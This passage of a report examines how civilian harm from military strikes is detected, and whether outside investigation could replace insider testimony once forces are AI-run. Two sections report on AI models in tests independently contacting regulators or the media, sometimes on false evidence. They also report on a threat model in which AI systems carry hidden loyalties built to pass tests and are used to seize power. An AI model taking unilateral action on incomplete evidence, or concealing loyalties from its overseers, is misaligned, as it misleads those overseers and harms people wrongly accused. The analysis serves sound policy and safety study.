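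Military disclosures and outside investigations each miss some harm that the other finds. Airwars, for example, learned of one Coalition strike in its records only when the Pentagon declared it to Congress in May 2020.

### Why insider reports are scarce and sometimes wrong

People who report harm from inside a force risk their careers. The Pentagon's inspector general found that Rear Admiral Brian Losey had illegally retaliated against whistleblowers, and the Navy refused to promote him only after senators pressured it, according to POGO's *Senator Questions Pentagon Watchdog's Independence*. Tate has said he lost his job after criticising the lack of action on Baghuz.

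Someone who takes classified material to a journalist also risks prison. In 2021 an American court sentenced Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, to 45 months for leaking documents about drone strikes. In Israel, the military censor can block a story after a soldier has talked to a journalist. GIJN's *+972 and Local Call* reports that the censor blocked 613 articles in 2023 and interfered with more than 2,700, and that both figures more than doubled in 2024. An editor there said that self-censorship was the worse problem, because journalists do not investigate stories they expect the censor to block.

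Fewer people may also be in a position to object. A senior Pentagon official told The Intercept that the administration had prepared the way for the boat strike by firing the top legal authorities of the Army and the Air Force. Korsak could raise the alarm about Baghuz because he was a lawyer working in the operations centre.

Insiders who talk usually know only part of what happened. The staff in Qatar saw the bombs hit the crowd at Baghuz but had not known the strike was coming. Even people who watched the same video of the boat disagreed about what it showed. Representative Adam Smith said the two men "weren't signaling to anybody", while three other sources said they had waved at the sky.

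Sources may also want to protect someone. The Washington Post's sources said that Bradley ordered the second strike to comply with an earlier order from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. Military Times (2025) describes a conflicting New York Times report that Hegseth had ordered a strike but not the killing of survivors. Bradley then testified that Hegseth had given no order to "kill them all", according to lawmakers from both parties who spoke to the BBC. His testimony is somewhat credible because it left him with the responsibility, but he may also have wanted to protect Hegseth, whom he worked for.

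Abraham guards against these problems by requiring several sources. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, he says he wants at least three people to confirm a claim if he has no documents, and has sometimes used 12. Some of his sources feel guilty about what they did, while others see nothing wrong with it. If both kinds describe the same procedure, a shared grudge is unlikely to explain their agreement. Three officers who heard the same rumour would still count as one source, so he also needs to know how each person learned what they report.

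### How outside and inside evidence reinforce each other

An outside finding makes it easier for an insider to talk. A reporter who already knows the date, the place and the weapon needs only a yes or no from an official, who can then reveal much less and take less risk. The Dutch role at Hawija and parts of the Minab inquiry came out in roughly this way, after outsiders had reported the deaths.

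The combination of insider and outside evidence is strongest when neither source could have copied the other. Syrians who photographed bodies at Baghuz had no access to the chat in Qatar, and the analysts had typed their messages before anyone published the photographs. Both described many women and children dead in the same camp at about the same time. The insiders' evidence also let Airwars settle its old record, which it now grades "confirmed".

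Outside evidence can also correct an insider's account in the military's favour. Central Command said that troops near Baghuz had reported no civilians in the area. Just Security notes that footage from an independent videographer suggests the ground troops may have been unable to see the crowd. That makes it less likely that they lied, though it does not explain why nobody checked the feed from the drone that had a clear view.

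Insiders can also tell outsiders what to look for. After the reporting on Israel's targeting software, Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the military's digital tools and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Relatives have named some of the men killed in the boat strikes, which the government has never done.

### Questions that stay closed

Outsiders usually need insiders or internal records to learn what a force knew, who approved a target and under what rule. The legal theory behind the boat strikes is in a classified Justice Department opinion. According to The Intercept, the opinion treats the drugs as the lawful target because cartels can sell them to buy weapons. Investigators could not have deduced that argument from bodies washed ashore.

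Evidence of concealment is a little easier to get, because outsiders can catch a force in a false statement. But to show that the falsehood was deliberate, they need to know what the speaker had been told. Even after a lawyer's complaint, an evaluator's search and a general's review, the public has not seen the task force's drone footage from Baghuz, so it remains unclear what the task force's commander could make out on the screen.

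## Could outside methods replace insider reports for AI-run forces?

The public knows what people in the force understood about the crowd at Baghuz because an analyst typed a message, a lawyer complained and an evaluator looked for the video. An AI-run force would employ far fewer such people, so outsiders would have to find out more for themselves or get the information from the AI systems.

### How far armed forces are automated

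No country had publicly fielded an AI-run force by early December 2026, but several are moving towards one. In September, Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will put the US military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star commander. The Pentagon wants the command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The plan still relies on people. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes new career paths for "autonomous warfighters".

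It is less clear how much these people will decide. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a January Pentagon memo apparently dropped the requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In November, Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) still used nearly the same phrase to describe the American position.

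Nobody can say how many autonomous weapons exist, partly because people disagree about what the term means, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. On a loose definition, even a landmine qualifies. For detecting harm, the definition matters less than whether any person sees the target before the strike or the result after it.

In Ukraine, an operator usually still chooses the target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains that both sides use machine vision at scale only for the last stretch of a flight, after that choice has been made. Fully autonomous attacks are still rare. According to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), the first to kill anyone was probably a test near Bakhmut about two years ago, in which ten drones killed at least two soldiers. Small Wars Journal (2026) traces the claim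 to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. If he is right, no outsider publicly identified the attack for about two years, and the public learned of it because someone in the defence industry disclosed it. However, the dead were soldiers at the front, whose deaths groups like Airwars do not record, so the case is weak evidence of how well outsiders would detect civilian deaths.

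### Fewer people who could talk

Automation moves people away from the harm their weapons do before it removes them. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, expects a "robotized front line" with troops farther from danger, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. At that distance, troops would also see less of what their weapons did.

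Suppose each person who sees a strike has a 1 per cent chance of reporting that it harmed civilians, independently of the others. If 50 people see it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent, but if only five see it, the chance is about 5 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and people in one unit influence each other, but the chance of a report falls quickly as the number of witnesses shrinks.

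The people who remain may each know much more, though. An engineer who maintains the targeting software for a whole fleet could describe thousands of strikes, as the officers who talked about Lavender did. An AI-run force might therefore produce fewer insider reports about single strikes but occasionally one about the whole system. Very few people could make such a report, and the force can screen and watch them more closely than it could an army.

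### The case for replacement

The argument for doing without insiders is that a missile leaves the same crater, fragments and grieving relatives whether a person or a program chose the target, and satellites photograph the damage either way. Machines also record more than soldiers do. A drone can store its route, its video and its software version, and loyalty to friends doesn't distort those records as it can a soldier's account.

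The last part of the argument is that programmers can make the machines report violations. The roboticist Ronald Arkin gave this as one reason autonomous systems could make war more ethical. He argued that machines teamed with soldiers could independently monitor everyone's conduct and report what they saw, and that their presence alone might discourage abuses by soldiers.

If all of this were true, survivors' testimony and satellite images would establish the harm, and the machines would provide information that only insiders can provide today, such as who approved a target and what they knew.

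### A drone without an antenna

A Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is the best test so far of the claim about physical evidence. A drone exploded near a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) cites an expert who called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

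Ukrainian investigators concluded from the wreckage that no human had steered the drone. It had a camera but no antenna for communicating with an operator, and it flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. It carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer's memory was unencrypted, so the investigators could see the terrain images the drone used to navigate and code showing which kinds of object it had been trained to attack. They said that an operator had sent it to a particular petrol station to pick out the propane tanks by itself. It failed to get round a building and blew up beside people who were sheltering.

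This case gave outsiders unusually detailed evidence because the weapon contained part of its instructions. When a human pilot bombs a house, the fragments do not show what the pilot was looking for. The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody controlled the last part of the flight. The evidence about the target is weaker, because Ukraine is a party to the war and its experts read the code. New York Times reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, but their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

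The public account came 49 days after the attack, and it was possible only because the Russians had left the computers' memory readable and several drones had failed to explode. A force can easily encrypt or erase that memory, so investigators should not expect to read many more of these computers.

Drones may also make the harm itself harder to find. A small drone usually kills fewer people than a large bomb, and outsiders are worst at detecting deaths that happen one or two at a time.

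### Whose drone was it?

Many of the best attributions so far have relied on careless people. Russian pilots talked on the radio as they bombed Syrian hospitals, and Russians posted videos of the convoy carrying the launcher that shot down flight MH17. Radio listeners can't record drones that transmit nothing, and a force with few soldiers will produce fewer indiscreet posts.

Mass-produced drones are also harder to trace. Bellingcat recognised the MH17 launcher by its dents and worn paint from years of use, but a drone that flies once and explodes has no such history. Its parts may not help either. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, but said that resellers sell them widely and that it cannot track each one. A Jetson Orin in the wreckage is therefore weak evidence of who launched the drone.

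The airframe still helps identify the attacker as long as only one side uses that type. Zaporizhzhia was an easy case because the wreckage came from Molniya drones, a Russian type, and Russia had been attacking the city in waves. Attribution will be much harder if several allies buy the same drone, or if one side captures and reuses the other's. Serial numbers could then identify a production batch, but investigators would need sales records to connect it to a buyer.

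### Jammed networks and dead cameras

A force that controls its drones by radio needs some of the same frequencies as the people it attacks, so it has to be careful about jamming those frequencies. Drones that navigate by stored images do not need a radio link, so a force that relied on them could black out phone networks over a whole town and still carry out its attack.

This would probably delay alarms more often than prevent them. Phones can film without a signal, and people carry the videos out later, as refugees from El Fasher brought out their testimony. But in the meantime, the harm can continue and physical traces disappear.

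Attacks on the people who record evidence are more serious, because the evidence may be lost with them. Some attacks are mistakes. In Baghdad in July 2007, an American helicopter crew mistook a Reuters photographer's camera for a weapon and killed him and a colleague. The public saw the crew's video nearly three years later, after a soldier leaked it. A program that recognises weapons by their shape could make the same mistake every time a long lens came into view. A commander could also set the program to look for cameras, and from outside, the resulting attacks would look the same as mistakes.

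### Was it a fault or an order?

If a drone hits a clinic, someone may have ordered the attack, the target list may have been out of date, the software may have mistaken the clinic for a barracks, or the drone may have missed. Outsiders already have trouble telling these causes apart when human forces are responsible, as with the school in Minab. Autonomous weapons make this harder because the people who launch them may not know the cause either. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that the operators at Zaporizhzhia had selected a category of target rather than a victim, and that once a drone is flying under jamming, nobody can verify what it detected, even afterwards.

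Outsiders can learn something about the cause of stray hits by comparing many strikes. Suppose 5 per cent of the buildings in a district are clinics, and four of ten stray hits land on clinics. If the drones had missed at random, the chance of four or more such hits would be about one in a thousand, so random misses are a poor explanation. But software that consistently confuses clinics with barracks would produce the same pattern as an order to bomb clinics.

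A force's response to a public alarm is more revealing. If it has received good evidence of the pattern, has had time to change its software and still goes on hitting clinics, somebody has at least decided to tolerate the strikes. This test can establish responsibility without access to the force's files, but only after more people have died.

### Who controls the logs?

Machines keep logs, but armed forces already have many logs that outsiders seldom see without a lawsuit like Khan's. Like an insider report, a log held only by the force can't help outsiders until someone releases it.

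Logs can also be inaccurate or lost, even when armies don't keep them secret. The US strike logs often gave the wrong position. An attack drone that carries its only log destroys it on impact, and it can't send a copy beforehand if it avoids detection by transmitting nothing. The strikes that nobody watches are therefore likely to have the poorest records, unless armies design the weapons differently.

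### Can the machines raise the alarm?

Arkin had in mind mixed teams in which machines watch soldiers. An AI-run force would have few soldiers to watch, so the machines would mostly have to report on themselves and each other. Lin, in *Robots in War*, imagines robots as "objective, unblinking observers" that report unethical behaviour "back to command". This would help a commander who wants to stop abuses, but the public would learn nothing from the reports if the commander had ordered the abuses or preferred to keep them quiet.

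AI systems have shown that they can report wrongdoing to outsiders. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes SnitchBench, a test of how often AI agents contact the authorities or the media when they find evidence of great harm. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes did this in tests when testers gave it email access and told it to act boldly. In one case it tried to alert American regulators to fraud in a drug trial. Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, found that how often models reported wrongdoing varied widely between model families. Models did so more often when their instructions told them to act morally, and less often when the task was more complicated.

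None of this shows that a weapon would report a massacre. The tests used office documents rather than drone video, and the results depended heavily on the instructions, which an armed force would set itself. A military customer can also insist that a supplier remove such behaviour. Human Rights Watch reports that the Pentagon now requires AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their products, and that Hegseth ordered the military to treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk after the company ruled out fully autonomous weapons.

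False alarms are another problem, and little can be learned about them from the tests, which measured how a model responds to damning evidence. Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 could misfire if given only incomplete or misleading information. In a sense the tests had already shown this, since the model reported a drug company that did not exist. An enemy could also plant false evidence, to stop an attack or to discredit every later alarm.

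Even fairly accurate reporting software would raise mostly false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 strikes break the rules, and the software flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It would raise 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so about 15 per cent of its alarms would be right. Investigators could still use the alarms as a list of strikes to check first. But if each alarm went straight to a newspaper, readers would soon stop paying attention.

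Copies of one program are also poor substitutes for many human witnesses. If 50 soldiers watch a killing, one may have the conscience to report it even if the other 49 do not. Drones running the same software will all fail to report the killing if that software does not classify it as a violation.

### Soldiers who refuse

The argument against replacing insiders is that soldiers can prevent harm by refusing an order, while outsiders can only raise an alarm afterward, however well they investigate. At My Lai in Vietnam in March 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US troops and villagers and helped some of the villagers escape. He and his crew also reported the killings to their superiors, but the Army concealed the killings. The public found out 20 months later, after Ron Ridenhour, a soldier who had heard about the massacre from men who were there, wrote to members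 of Congress.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a more general version of this argument in a 2025 report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and people who refuse or talk are a check on them. AI systems that do the same work would remove that check. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, warns that the danger is greatest if one project is far ahead of its competitors or if armed forces deploy fully autonomous systems. It also warns that the head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems that nobody else could detect.

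Their subject is coups, but the argument applies at least as well to killings of civilians abroad, where the victims have no vote and few allies. It also rests on a somewhat optimistic view of soldiers. Most of the men at My Lai neither refused nor reported anything, and the Marines at Haditha kept quiet. An AI-run force would lose the occasional Thompson or Ridenhour, who matters a great deal when he appears but can't be relied on to appear.

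The three researchers recommend rules that require AI systems to follow the law, which would in effect give the machines some power to refuse illegal orders. A machine that always refused to fire at ambulances would be a better safeguard than most soldiers. But outsiders would have to trust whoever wrote and tested the rules, and anyone who built a secret loyalty into a system would design it to pass the tests.

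Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) objects to weapons that select targets by processing sensor data rather than by human input, and its press release, *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), lists the right to a remedy among the rights such weapons would violate. If a drone kills a family because of an error that no one foresaw, a court may find no person who intended the deaths, and so nobody to prosecute, even if outside investigators documented them perfectly. This problem affects criminal trials more than other remedies, because a state could pay compensation without proving anyone's intent.

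### How many incidents before a correction?

Speed may be a bigger problem for outside methods than any of these. Suppose a force causes r harmful incidents a day, all from the same cause, and outsiders detect each one with probability p. On average, the first incident they detect will be number 1/p. If the force then takes L days to correct the cause, another rL incidents happen in the meantime. The expected total before the correction is therefore about:

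1/p + rL

The table starts from p = 0.25 and L = 19 days. The value of L comes from the 2021 Kabul strike, which had the fastest official admission among the cases compared earlier.

| Incidents a day (r) | Chance of detection (p) | Days to correction (L) | Up to first detection | During the delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 19 | 4 | 38 | 42 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 19 | 4 | 380 | 384 |
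| 20 | 0.5 | 19 | 2 | 380 | 382 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 9.5 | 4 | 190 | 194 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 19 | 100 | 38 | 138 |

At 20 incidents a day, doubling the chance of detection prevents two incidents, while halving the delay prevents 190. Most incidents happen during the delay whenever L is longer than 1/(pr) days. With p at 0.25, that threshold is two days at two incidents a day and about five hours at 20 a day. Governments rarely admit a mistake within five hours, let alone correct it. If correction took as long as the Pentagon's admission over Saada, about 470 days, there would be roughly 940 incidents at the slower rate and 9,400 at the faster one.

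The last row of the table describes a place that outsiders can barely see, where detection matters more than delay, but it also describes a force that ignores most reports. In early 2018 the Coalition accepted about 4 per cent of the reports it assessed. If outsiders detect a quarter of incidents and the force acts on 4 per cent of reports, the effective p is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. Improving outside investigation would then achieve much less than getting the force to believe the reports it receives.

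The model generously assumes that detection is immediate, the two rates are constant, one alarm is enough, and the correction works completely. Real incidents have many causes, and each cause would need its own correction. The delay would probably also grow with the tempo, because a small office that receives five alarms a day will fall behind sooner than one that receives five a month. But a run of similar incidents might convince officials faster than a single one.

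Automation can make mistakes faster to correct. After a human force makes a mistake, it has to retrain thousands of people, and some of them will forget. A software update can correct every drone that receives it within hours, although a bad update could also raise r across the whole fleet overnight. In an AI-run force, L could therefore be much shorter than anything armies have managed so far, provided that somebody decides to act. But if the government wants the harm, L has no limit unless somebody else can force the government to stop.

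### Logs, inspectors and a duty to publish

Armed forces could make up for some of the lost witnesses by keeping logs that outsiders can check without reading them. The software computes a hash of each strike record together with the hash of the record before it:

hash of record 40 = H(record 40, hash of record 39)

Every day the force sends the latest hash of its strike records to an outside body such as a court. The hash reveals nothing about the strikes. But if anyone later alters a record, its hash and all the later ones change and no longer match those the court holds. To stop a force from leaving out a strike, each weapon could receive a number before launch, and auditors could compare the numbers used with the quantity the force bought.

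This would have helped with Baghuz, where nobody could say what had happened to the task force's footage. It would not prove that a record was accurate when it was made, and it would not help with a drone that never transmits its data. Armies would have to add a protected recorder to such weapons, or at least log the instructions each one received before launch.

Inspectors could then rerun the decision, which is impossible with a soldier. Using the stored sensor data and the same version of the software, they could check whether it still picks the clinic. If it does so only when the clinic's address is on the target list, a person or a database put it there. If it does so without the list, the software probably misread the building. A replay shows what the software does without fully explaining why, but that may be enough to tell a fault from an order.

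Random inspection also works well when a force carries out strikes at a high rate, because the sample does not need to grow with the number of strikes. If 5 per cent of strikes broke the rules, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one violation, whether the force carried out 1,000 strikes or 100,000. This assumes that the inspectors draw from a complete list of strikes and recognise a violation when they see one.

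Armies reasonably object that an enemy who learned how the software recognises targets could learn to fool it. Inspectors with security clearances who report to a legislature or a court would reduce that risk. But they would have to be independent of the force, and most legislatures have shown little interest in this kind of work.

A legal duty to publish strike data would be cheaper and would help outsiders most directly. If a force had to release each strike's time, coordinates and weapon type within a few days, families would know whose aircraft was responsible, and investigators could search for harm at places nobody had reported. Assessors could no longer reject a complaint because they couldn't find the strike in their own log. An AI-run force could produce such a list automatically. The enemy usually knows where the bombs fell, so publishing the data after a short delay seems to pose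 only a modest security risk. Some covert operations would need an exception, though, and governments would be tempted to apply it too broadly.

An international version is unlikely soon. In November 2026, talks in Geneva among the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended without a mandate for a treaty, and a group of experts will report back in 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*). According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the final text uses "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the experts' latest draft covered human control before and during deployment but left a gap for weapons that operate where nobody can observe them.

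National rules are more promising, provided they are set by statute rather than by executive order. In 2016 President Obama ordered the US government to publish yearly figures for strikes outside active war zones, including those by the CIA, and for the deaths they caused. President Trump cancelled that requirement in 2019 with his own order. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, which revealed the 153 deaths in Yemen, has survived because a statute requires it, but that statute does not cover the CIA.
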